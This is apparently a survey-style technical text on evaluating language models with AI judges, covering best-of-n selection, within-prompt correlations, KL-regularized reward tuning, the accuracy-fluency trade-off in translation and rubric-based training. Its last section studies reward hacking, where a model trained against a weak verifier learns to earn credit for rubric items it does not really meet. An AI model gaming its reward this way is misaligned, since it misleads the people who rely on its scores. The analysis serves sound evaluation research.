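|---|---|---|
| Noisy ratings | Grade the same answers several times and average the grades | The correlation moves away from zero |
| Ceiling effect | Use a finer scale or stricter grade definitions | The correlation moves away from zero as the grades spread out |
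| Halo effect | Use a different judge for each criterion | The correlation falls |
| Combined models or questions | Compare answers to the same question, and answers from the same model | The correlation changes |
| Unrelated criteria | Make all these changes together | The correlation stays near zero |

Averaging repeated grades from one judge does not remove that judge's consistent mistakes, so some of the grades should come from other judges. The other judges should belong to different model families, because judges from the same family may share errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports that, after adjusting for how judges use the scale, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

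Researchers could already run most of these checks on the 11,892 repair answers. Those answers cannot show whether the models' developers weakened the correlation earlier, by choosing versions with high overall scores or by training that raised scores on some criteria more than others. Testing that would require grades for the versions the developers rejected and for the models before training.

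## Picking the best of several answers with an AI judge

In *best-of-n selection*, a language model generates n answers to one prompt, a judge scores each of them, and the system shows the user only the answer with the highest score. The judge can be a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions, or a *reward model*, which developers train on examples of better and worse answers to score new ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2* that the procedure leaves the weights of the generating model unchanged. Its result can therefore be no better than the best of the n answers.

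The pool is now the n answers to one prompt, and the selected set is a single answer. To pick well, a judge has to score better answers to the same prompt above worse ones. Recognizing that answers to easy prompts are usually better than answers to hard ones doesn't help with this. But developers often validate a judge by calculating one correlation across all prompts and answers, and both abilities raise that correlation.

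### Overall and within-prompt correlation

A 2026 benchmark measured the two abilities separately, using four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Across all the answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores that stood for true quality. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

The benchmark also measured how much the judge's picks improved on random ones. Always picking the answer with the highest reference score gives the largest possible gain over a random pick. The judge achieved 21% of that gain (95% interval 19% to 23%). It picked the best of the four answers for about 32% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

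The overall correlation is higher because most of the variation lies between prompts. It is the sum of two parts:

overall r = √(B₁B₂) × r between prompts + √(W₁W₂) × r within prompts

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores and in the reference scores that come from differences between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the shares that come from differences within prompts. In this benchmark, B₁ was 74% and B₂ was 81%. The second part is therefore 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06, and the other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts received good answers. A judge that chose among the four answers at random could still have an overall correlation of 0.41. A judge with the same agreement about prompts and a perfect within-prompt correlation of 1 would have an overall correlation of only 0.63.

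A judge that is bad at picking the best answer can still compare whole systems well, as GPT-4.1 did in the 2025 translation competition. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five model configurations, one of them deliberately unhelpful, on Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's average scores put 91% of the pairs in the right order.

### What counted as true quality

The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people. The benchmark builds on data that Landesberg and Narayan collected, in which GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano served as the judge. The 21% figure is therefore a share of the improvement as measured by GPT-5's scores.

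GPT-5 graded each answer only once, at a setting that makes its grades vary from one run to the next. This noise matters most within prompts, where the real differences between answers are small. Nobody measured the amount of noise, but if it made up half of the within-prompt variance in the reference scores, correcting for attenuation would raise the judge's within-prompt correlation from 0.27 to 0.38.

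A test with objectively correct answers gives a similar result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides 32 answers to each of 2,555 problems that a program can mark as right or wrong. On 512 of the mathematics problems, a judge had an overall correlation of 0.38 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.30, and selecting answers by its scores achieved about 30% of the gain from perfect selection. The two correlations are closer together here because 70% of the variance in correctness is within prompts.

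The results also depend on which answers the judge chooses from. The four Arena answers came from similar configurations of Llama models. When the benchmark added answers from the deliberately unhelpful configuration, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the perfect gain rose from 21% to 67%. As with the outlier translation systems, a few obviously bad items made the test easier, but the judge had not become better at choosing between good answers.

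In ordinary use, all n answers come from the same model with the same instructions, so they may differ even less. A pilot of this kind had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, but captured only 2% of the perfect gain. The pilot covered only 24 prompts, so the margin of error is roughly 35 percentage points.

### The gain to expect from a given correlation

Under simple assumptions, the share of the perfect gain equals the within-prompt correlation. Let J be the judge's score and Q the true quality of an answer, both standardized among possible answers to the same prompt. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

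Q = rJ + e

where e is independent of J. Write m for the average of the highest of n independent standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

- The answer with the highest judge score has an average J of m.
- Selecting on J does not affect e, so the average quality of that answer is rm.
- Perfect selection would give an average quality of m, and a random pick would give 0.
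- The judge therefore captures rm/m = r of the perfect gain, whatever the number of answers.

For the Arena judge, the winner's average score should be 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's mean, but its average quality should be only 0.28 above. This gap is an example of the *winner's curse*, the inflation of the winner's own score, which is separate from changes in correlations. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, also found this inflation when developers choose the best-scoring prompt or program on a benchmark.

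The formula predicts that the Arena judge would capture 27% of the perfect gain, somewhat more than the observed 21%. Its predictions are more accurate for five judges that the same benchmark tested on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of perfect gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
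| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

All five shares are within about six percentage points of the prediction, and with 500 prompts, chance alone could produce differences of that size. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because the reference scores came from GPT-5, and judges from the same model family tend to share errors.

The formula is less accurate when quality is far from normally distributed. In a test on 300 RewardBench 2 questions, each with one good answer and three bad ones, a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 achieved 87% of the gain from perfect selection. On HelpSteer2, where each prompt had two answers, a judge with nearly the same correlation achieved only 50%.

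The formula can also fail when n is large, because it implies that generating more answers always helps as m keeps rising. Frick and colleagues plotted the average correctness of reward models' picks as the number of answers rose from 1 to 32. On a programming test, many reward models' picks eventually got worse. A larger set is more likely to include an answer that the reward model greatly overrates, and at that point a higher score no longer means higher expected quality.

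More candidates also lower the chance of picking the best one, even if the judge is equally good throughout. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of AI research agents, reports that they were less accurate at picking a verified good run from among four to seven flawed ones than at picking it over one flawed run. If a judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors and it scores the good run above any single flawed run 80% of the time, it will score the good run above all of five flawed runs only about 51% of the time. A fall in accuracy is therefore expected and does not by itself show that the judge has trouble with larger sets.

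### Ties and direct comparisons

The Arena judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. In 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt, both answers got the same score. If several answers share the top score, the system has to choose among them in some other way, such as randomly.

How much ties reduce the gain depends on where they occur. Suppose a judge uses only two scores and gives the higher one to 79% of answers. About 67% of pairs are then tied. The average standardized score of the winner among four is 0.51 instead of 1.03, so the judge achieves only half the gain that the formula predicts from its correlation. If it gives the higher score to 21% of answers instead, ties are just as common, but it loses only about 4% of the predicted gain. Ties among the best answers reduce the gain most, and a judge that gives high grades to almost everything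 will produce many of them.

In a 500-prompt subset of the Arena data, two or more answers shared the highest score on 99% of prompts. These ties could explain why the judge captured 21% instead of 27%, but scoring each answer five times and averaging reduced shared top scores to 29% of prompts and raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Most of the ties therefore seem to have hidden little information that the judge could have used. Malik and colleagues also found that general-purpose language models rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave several candidates the same rating.

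Rescaling the scores can raise the overall correlation without improving the picks. A rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the winner unchanged, except where it creates or breaks ties. When the benchmark's researchers fitted such a rescaling for the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while the share of the perfect gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

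Asking the judge to compare two answers directly can work much better than asking it to score each one separately. In an audit with two answers per prompt, separate scoring captured 21.1% of the gain from perfect selection, while direct comparison captured 61.2%. The instructions allowed a tie only if the two answers were indistinguishable, so the judge had to look for small differences that its separate scores did not reflect.

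That improvement did not carry over to four answers. In a test with 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the perfect gain when it compared all six pairs of answers and 26% when it scored the answers separately. The comparisons also used 2.4 times as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 69% with comparisons and 80% with separate scores. Both samples are too small to establish that comparisons are worse, but the results are good reason not to expect 61% in general.

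### Accuracy and helpfulness among the winners

Best-of-n selection also changes the correlation between criteria. Suppose the judge grades accuracy and helpfulness, adds the two grades and picks the answer with the highest sum. Assume also that the grades are standardized and jointly normal among answers to the same prompt. The formula for a cutoff on the sum still applies, except that v is now the variance of the highest of n standard normal draws.

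| Answers per prompt | v | Correlation among winners, r = 0 before selection | Correlation among winners, r = 0.5 before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.49 | −0.34 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.30 | −0.54 | −0.06 |

For two unrelated criteria, the formula reduces to (v − 1)/(v + 1). With four answers, v is 0.49, so the correlation is −0.34. Keeping the top quarter of a single large pool would keep the same share of answers but give a correlation of −0.61. Picking the best of four distorts the correlation less because each prompt contributes one winner even if all four of its answers are poor, so the winners' total scores vary more.

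These figures describe the judge's own grades. If people grade the winners afterwards, the effect on their grades depends on how closely the judge's total agrees with theirs. Let ρ be the within-prompt correlation between the judge's total and the sum of the human grades for the two criteria. If the human grades are unrelated before selection and the judge tracks both equally well, the general formula for selection on a related score gives

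r′ = −ρ²(1 − v) / (2 − ρ²(1 − v))

Picking the best of four answers with a judge of ρ = 0.27 produces a correlation of only −0.02 among the human grades, compared with −0.14 for a judge of ρ = 0.70. Picking with a weak judge achieves little of the possible gain and, for the same reason, changes the correlation little. The selected answers could therefore show a clear trade-off in the judge's grades and almost none in the human grades. The Arena benchmark could not test this because its judge gave only a single score for overall quality.

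### Why the change can disappear in pooled data

An analyst who collects the winners from thousands of prompts may not see a negative correlation. Every prompt supplies exactly one winner, so selection removes no prompts, and any correlation that comes from differences in prompt difficulty survives.

Suppose that 80% of the variance in each criterion lies between prompts, close to the 81% for overall quality in the Arena reference scores. Let the two criteria correlate at 0.5 between prompts and at 0 within them. Across all answers, the correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Best-of-4 selection on the sum changes the within-prompt part as follows:

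- The covariance falls from 0 to (v − 1)/2 = −0.25 of the original within-prompt variance, which adds 0.2 × −0.25 = −0.05 to the total covariance.
- The variance of each criterion falls to (v + 1)/2 = 0.75 of its original within-prompt value, so the total variance is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95.
- The correlation across all winners is (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95 = 0.37.

With 16 answers per prompt, the pooled correlation would be 0.35. The analyst sees the correlation fall from 0.40 to 0.37 and might conclude that selection hardly matters, although the part due to differences within prompts has gone from 0 to −0.34. The pooled figure correctly describes the winners, but it is a poor guide to whether, among the possible winners for the same prompt, the more accurate ones are also more helpful.

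Researchers can't calculate the within-prompt correlation among winners when each prompt has only one winner. They could measure it by generating 40 answers to each prompt, dividing them at random into ten groups of four, and comparing the ten winners.

### Benchmarks of reward models

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. One such benchmark, RewardBench 2, contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model must score the one correct answer higher than three incorrect ones, so random scoring would succeed 25% of the time.

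Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict the results of best-of-n selection. They generated 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, used each of 113 reward models to pick the answer it scored highest, and scored the picks. Across models, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average result of the picks.

This is strong evidence that RewardBench 2 helps a developer choose between reward models, but it does not show that any of them picks well, because the correlation would stay the same if every model's gain shrank in the same proportion. If the 113 models captured between 5% and 25% of the perfect gain, in roughly the order of their benchmark scores, the correlation could still be 0.87. Among the five Arena judges, overall correlation with the reference had a 0.97 correlation with the share of the perfect gain captured, yet two of the five captured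 less than a quarter of it.

The 0.87 figure also depends on how much the reward models differ. The paper gives individual results for 17 of them, including three that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation calculated from those results is 0.92 for all 17 models and 0.66 without those three. A developer choosing between two good reward models should therefore expect less help from the benchmark than the 0.87 figure implies.

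The answers also had to vary in quality. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger language models as generators, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked, and the results were less informative about the reward models. They switched to a weaker generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose answers varied more. That was a sensible way to compare reward models, but the 0.87 may not hold for a developer whose chatbot already gives mostly good answers.

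## How tuning on a reward ties likelihood to quality

Best-of-n selection discards most of a language model's answers without changing the model. Developers can also train the model to give high-scoring answers. This training makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, but in the ideal case it excludes none. Under simple assumptions, it raises the average grades and leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged.

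### The reward-tuned distribution

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. A model that only maximizes reward may drift toward strange answers that the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model:

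average reward − β × KL(q, p)

KL(q, p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log q(y) − log p(y) over the tuned model's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The distribution that maximizes this objective is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

- y is a possible answer to the prompt, and p(y) is its probability under the original model.
- r(y) is the reward for that answer.
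- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows larger changes.
- Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.
- q(y) is the answer's probability under the ideally tuned model.

Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. For any candidate model, the objective equals β times the difference between log Z and the candidate's divergence from q. That divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the candidate is q. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

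If one answer earns β more reward than another, tuning multiplies its odds relative to the other by about 2.7. Any answer that was possible before tuning is still possible.

### Why the correlations stay the same

Let A and H be an answer's grades for accuracy and helpfulness, standardized and jointly normal among possible answers to one prompt. Because r now stands for the reward, write ρ for their correlation. Let the reward be A + H. The original density is proportional to

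exp(−(A² − 2ρAH + H²) / (2(1 − ρ²)))

and tuning multiplies it by exp((A + H)/β).

- The spread of each grade and the correlation between them depend only on the terms in A², H² and AH.
- The reward adds terms in A and H alone, so it changes neither.
- Completing the square shows that the new density has the same shape, with its center moved by (1 + ρ)/β on each criterion.

With more criteria, tuning shifts each criterion's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β, whatever weights the reward uses. This holds even for criteria that the reward leaves out.

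Keeping the top 10% of answers by the sum of two unrelated criteria raises each criterion's average by 1.24 standard deviations and creates a correlation of −0.71 between them. Tuning with β = 0.81 raises the averages by the same amount but leaves the correlation at zero, because it shifts the whole distribution of answers without narrowing it.

If the criteria start out unrelated, the result doesn't require normal distributions. Since exp((A + H)/β) equals exp(A/β) times exp(H/β), the criteria stay unrelated for the same reason as when each has its own minimum.

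We cannot tell from the gain in quality which kind of selection produced it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared best-of-n selection with reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the formula for q. A reference measure of quality followed the same square-root-logarithmic pattern under both methods as the comparison budget grew.

### When tuning does change correlations

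The result can fail when grades are bounded and the criteria are already correlated. Suppose each answer either passes or fails on accuracy and on helpfulness, half of all answers pass on each, and the two correlate at 0.5. The reward is the number of passes. If tuning multiplies an answer's relative probability by ten for each pass, 96% of answers pass on each criterion and the correlation falls to 0.20. The odds ratio between the criteria stays at 9, but the correlation coefficient shrinks because so few answers fail.

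The shape of the reward matters more. Many developers now train on a pass/fail reward, such as whether a program accepts the answer to a mathematics problem. Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the ideal tuned model approaches the original model restricted to passing answers, which amounts to applying a cutoff.

The table shows how the correlation changes before that point. Its values are for a hypothetical case in which accuracy and helpfulness are unrelated and normally distributed in the original model, and an answer passes if the sum of its two scores is in the top 10%.

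| Share of answers that pass | β | Correlation of accuracy and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (original model) | – | 0 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.23 | −0.28 |
| 99% | 0.15 | −0.65 |
| 100% | approaching 0 | −0.71 |

Moderate tuning produces a positive correlation because the model gives a mix of excellent and ordinary answers, and the excellent ones tend to be better on both criteria. The correlation becomes negative only when few ordinary answers remain. A developer could therefore see the correlation rise and then fall during training, even though the reward had not changed.

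Other non-linear rewards also change the correlation. If each extra point of the total adds less reward than the last, tuning narrows the spread of the total and lowers the correlation. If the reward multiplies the two grades instead of adding them, raising one grade adds more reward when the other is high, and the correlation rises.

Real training may also fall short of the ideal solution. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid, and several candidate models. One candidate gives valid outputs 93% of the time and keeps their original proportions. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time, but 88% of all its outputs are the same one. When β is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. The ideal distribution would beat both, but a neural network may be unable to represent it, and then a small β pushes training toward a few safe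 outputs. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty entirely. Under such an objective, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as one that gives every correct answer in its original proportion.

A model that has collapsed in this way gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time. Scores on each criterion then hardly vary within a prompt, so any correlation between criteria across the model's answers comes mainly from differences between prompts.

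### Likelihood and reward across collections of text

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, used the formula for q to argue that a tuned model has to trade reward against likelihood under the original model. Taking logarithms gives

log p(y) + r(y)/β = log q(y) + log Z

If we average both sides over N texts sampled from the tuned model, the average of log q(y) will be close to a constant, the negative of the model's entropy, by the law of large numbers. The probability that it differs from this constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log q(y) across texts. The average log-probability under the original model plus the average reward divided by β is therefore nearly constant. If one collection of texts has an average reward higher than another's by β, its average log-probability under the original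 model should be lower by about 1.

The result holds for collections of texts but not for single long texts. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that the average log-probability of a long text settles near a value specific to that text, so there is no one constant for all long texts.

Tan and colleagues tested the prediction with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model tuned for helpfulness. The model answered 1,000 prompts twice under each of 25 combinations of sampling method and *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more common when raised. Across single texts, log-probability and reward had a rank correlation of 0.38. Across collections of texts, the correlation between average log-probability and average reward was −0.93, because higher temperatures gave less likely texts with higher rewards.

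The researchers made the 50,000 plotted collections by resampling each combination's 2,000 texts. Each collection contained 200,000 draws, so collections from the same combination had nearly identical averages. The correlation is therefore based on about 25 data points. If these were independent, it would still be strong, with a 95% interval of −0.97 to −0.84.

Two further results are weaker evidence. The correlation across collections was −0.92 in a simulation with 1,000 artificial items and −0.97 in a model tuned directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. In both cases, Tan and colleagues calculated the reward from the ratio of q(y) to p(y), so a text's reward automatically falls as its probability under the original model rises, unless q(y) rises with it.

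### Where the reversal comes from

The law of large numbers alone cannot explain the negative correlation, because it makes the average log-probability and the average reward each nearly constant, not just their sum. Small random differences remain between collections, but averaging N independent texts divides the covariance and both variances by N, so the correlation doesn't change. If likelihood and reward correlate at 0.38 across a model's texts, their averages also correlate at 0.38 across large random collections of those texts.

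A negative correlation must therefore come from differences in how the researchers produced the collections. In the simulation, they built collections with a wide range of average log-probabilities, most of which would almost never occur by chance. They then calculated the correlation only for collections whose average log q(y) was close to its expected value. This conditions on a sum, so the two parts must trade off, just as accuracy and helpfulness do at a fixed total score.

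With the Llama model, the collections differed in temperature and sampling method. If temperature acts on the probabilities of whole answers, raising it increases the average reward only when, among answers to the same prompt, those with higher rewards tend to have a lower q(y). Since log q(y) is log p(y) plus r(y)/β and a constant, those answers must also have a lower p(y). So the correlation between likelihood and reward within each prompt was probably negative, and the correlation of 0.38 across single texts probably came from prompts whose answers were both likely and highly rewarded. This inference is uncertain because temperature actually acts on one word at a time. It could be tested directly with the two answers per prompt in each combination of temperature and sampling method.

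If this is right, the reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, as Tan and colleagues say, but the important contrast is between differences across prompts and differences among answers to the same prompt, not between single texts and collections.

Tuning does not have to make text less likely under the original model. As 1/β increases, the average of log p(y) changes at a rate equal to its within-prompt covariance with the reward among the tuned model's answers. If that covariance is positive, stronger tuning raises both the average reward and the average log p(y).

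A developer can also set the balance deliberately. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), adding the original log-probability to the reward is equivalent to changing the original model's temperature before tuning.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) later measured a related effect by training models on human-written responses and giving more weight to the ones people preferred. This made the models better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, but in all four combinations of model and dataset, it made unseen human responses less likely than training with equal weights did. Giving more weight to the rejected responses also made unseen human responses less likely. These results neither confirm nor contradict the trade-off, because they concern the probability of human text under the tuned model, whereas Tan and colleagues measured the probability of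 the tuned model's text under the original one.

### Accuracy and fluency in translation

Translation allows a clearer comparison because researchers have many translations of the same sentence. In *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) noticed that translators describe accuracy and fluency as competing goals, while people who rate translations find the two hard to tell apart.

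One German translation of "I issued you a refund of the book" uses the ordinary word for "gave" and scored 23 out of 25 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another uses the right verb, but in a tense normally reserved for formal writing, and scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency.

Lim and colleagues first measured both qualities with a translation model. For a source sentence x and a translation y, accuracy was log p(x|y), which is high if the source can be recovered from the translation, and fluency was log p(y). Bayes' rule gives

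log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

For a given source sentence, log p(x) is fixed. If translators consider only translations with p(y|x) close to the maximum, the right-hand side is nearly constant, so accuracy and fluency must trade off among those translations, as two criteria do under a high cutoff on their sum.

The researchers then calculated the correlations for three sets of translations.

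| Translations | Source passages | Model estimates, whole corpus | Human ratings, whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators in process studies | 399 | 0.63 | – |
| Learners of translation | 1,079 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Machine translation systems | 11,219 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Within single source passages, most correlations were negative. This held for the model estimates in all three sets and for the human ratings in both rated sets. The reversal is therefore clear for machine translations in both the model estimates and the human ratings. The learners' human ratings had no positive correlation to reverse, although Lim and colleagues count this set as another case of Simpson's paradox. More than 60% of the ratings in this set were at the maximum for each quality, which may have hidden a relationship.

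Sentence length probably explains much of the positive correlation in the model estimates. A long sentence has a lower total log-probability than a short one, however good its translation, so length lowers both estimates and makes them look related. The human ratings do not depend on length this directly, and their correlation across the machine translations was smaller.

Selection explains only part of the trade-off among translations of the same sentence. Lim and colleagues ran simulations with numbers in place of sentences, generating 10,000 candidate translations for each source. The trade-off was strongest among the 10% with the highest p(y|x), as expected if selection contributes to it. But when each simulated translation had more than one dimension, most sources showed a trade-off even among all the candidates. The most fluent candidates in these simulations are close to the average,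 while the best match for an unusual source is far from it, so fluency and matching the source conflict even without selection.

The selection argument also fails to explain the human ratings. If it did, sentences with a strong trade-off in the model's estimates would tend to have a strong one in the human ratings too. The correlation between the two trade-offs was 0.003 for the learners and 0.022 for the machine translations.

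### Later evidence on the translation trade-off

*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. It defined a system's naturalness as how closely its output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. Under this definition, requiring more naturalness can never raise the best achievable accuracy, and a perfectly accurate system is almost never perfectly natural. For example, the German word *Lehrerin* means a female teacher. Translating it as "teacher" in "My teacher is nice" loses the gender, but "My female teacher is nice" sounds odd in English.

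Their experiments are less informative than the proof. They generated 1,024 translations of each sentence and, for many different weightings of accuracy and naturalness, picked the one with the highest weighted score. The average scores formed a downward-sloping curve, but this procedure can never produce an upward-sloping one. They also found that accuracy and fluency rose together among weak systems in the 2024 WMT competition but moved in opposite directions among the best. Among systems that no other system beats on both qualities, higher accuracy always comes with lower fluency, even in random data, so selection could produce the same pattern.

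Adequacy and fluency trade off among the best systems, but across all systems they rank most pairs in the same order. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) found that the two criteria ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders across five WMT datasets, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.33 to 0.48.

*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) reports only a weak trade-off between fluency and faithfulness, based on automatic scores for 130,486 paragraphs from 106 novels. The rank correlation was −0.04 overall and −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both measures, which hides part of any trade-off, and adjusting for length with the paper's published correlations gives about −0.08. The correlation was weaker, and often not statistically significant,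 for translations by TranslateGemma, a recent language model. These correlations combine different source paragraphs, so they do not directly test the claim by Lim and colleagues about translations of the same passage.

The balance between the two qualities also affects which automatic metric looks best. Adequacy varied more than fluency among the WMT systems, so the total human score mostly followed adequacy, and metrics that measure adequacy ranked higher. Shayegh and colleagues tried to correct this by adding artificial systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) abandons that approach because nobody knows what mix of systems would be unbiased. It instead gives the real systems unequal weights, chosen to reach the user's preferred balance between adequacy and fluency while staying as close to equal as possible.

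## Which criteria rise and fall when a model is trained on a rubric

Training a model on a rubric improves some qualities of its answers more than others, and can make some qualities worse. In the most detailed experiments so far, models learned to include more of the content that their rubrics rewarded, but judges who graded the answers without a rubric found them less accurate, less concise and worse overall.

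### From a rubric to a reward

In this kind of training, each prompt has its own rubric. A verifier marks each item as met or unmet in the model's answer, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

If the items have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the answer meets the first two, the reward is 5/6. When an item describes a fault, the answer earns that item's weight by avoiding the fault. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that rewarding a correct final answer in mathematics is the special case of a rubric with one item.

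Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, a training method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, often 16. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. As in best-of-n selection, only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so if all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

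### Weak and strong verifiers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheap model, and the strong verifier was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. Before this training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both.

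With the strong verifier, the training reward and the panel's reward rose together. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward rose much less and then leveled off. To measure how far the model was exploiting verifier errors, every 25 training steps the researchers identified the items the verifier had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

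| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

The share also rose by about 25 percentage points when they trained versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts with the weak verifier.

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if wrong credits aren't becoming more common. Suppose that in every 25-step period the verifier wrongly credits four new items per hundred. Early in training, the model also learns to meet six new items per hundred, so 40% of the new credits are wrong. Later it learns to meet only two, and the share rises to 67% with the same number of wrong credits. The widening gap between the training reward and the panel's reward is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how many items the model has just learned to meet.

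Ordinary grading errors can account for most of the credits that the strong verifier gave and the panel rejected. On the untrained model's medical answers, 4.8% of the verifier's verdicts credited an item that the panel rejected, and 3.2% missed an item that the panel accepted. If the answers met about 30% of the items, the verifier credited about 32%, and about 15% of those credits were wrong. The same calculation gives 17% for science. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong verifier reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but the rate of rejected credits starts close to the ordinary error rate and doesn't rise, so it is little evidence that the model learned to exploit anything. The panel also may not be a better grader than the strong verifier. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical and science experts, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80 and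 the weak one 75 to 76.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer had left unstated or unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point or a mere mention of the topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

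Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested more directly whether verifiers give credit only when the required content is present. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the rubric item in question. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the items it had credited in the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. The chance of credit for an ordinary answer that lacks the content is probably lower, because these percentages cover only answers that had already earned credit, some of them probably wrongly.

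### Scores that rise and then fall

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the two medical runs on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was the grader.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. The researchers report a 25% loss, which does not match their own scores. Chance may exaggerate the fall slightly, because step 200 is the highest of ten measurements. The model still finished well above its starting score, so training on a weak verifier helped overall by this measure.

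Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a larger decline. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini and used both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade its answers to other sets of prompts. On medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

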